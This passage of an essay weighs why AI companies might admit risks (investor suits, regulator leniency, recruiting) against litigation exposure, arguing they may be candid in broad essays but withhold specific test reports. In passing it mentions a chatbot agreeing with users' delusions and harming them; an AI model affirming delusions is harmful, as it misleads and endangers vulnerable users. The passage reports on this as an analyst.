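Some people expect companies to keep making admissions because they think the benefits outweigh the harm a plaintiff's lawyer could do by quoting them. Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out. Regulators often treat a company more leniently if it reports its own failures, and an executive who wants Congress to regulate the industry has to explain why it is dangerous. A researcher who worries about AI may prefer to work for a company that admits the problem is unsolved.

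The statements made since June 2026 fit this view, but broad statements bring the greatest rewards and are the least useful to plaintiffs. An executive can impress a recruit by saying that nobody fully understands these models, and the remark will not prove that the company's chatbot hurt anyone. A table showing how often the chatbot agreed with delusions would help an injured user far more, so the company's lawyers have more reason to keep it from being published. A company could therefore become more candid in its essays but less candid in its test reports.

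The rewards also do little to reduce the ignorance that Wagner described. An investor has a strong claim if a company hid a bad test result, but suing over a test that the company never ran is much harder.
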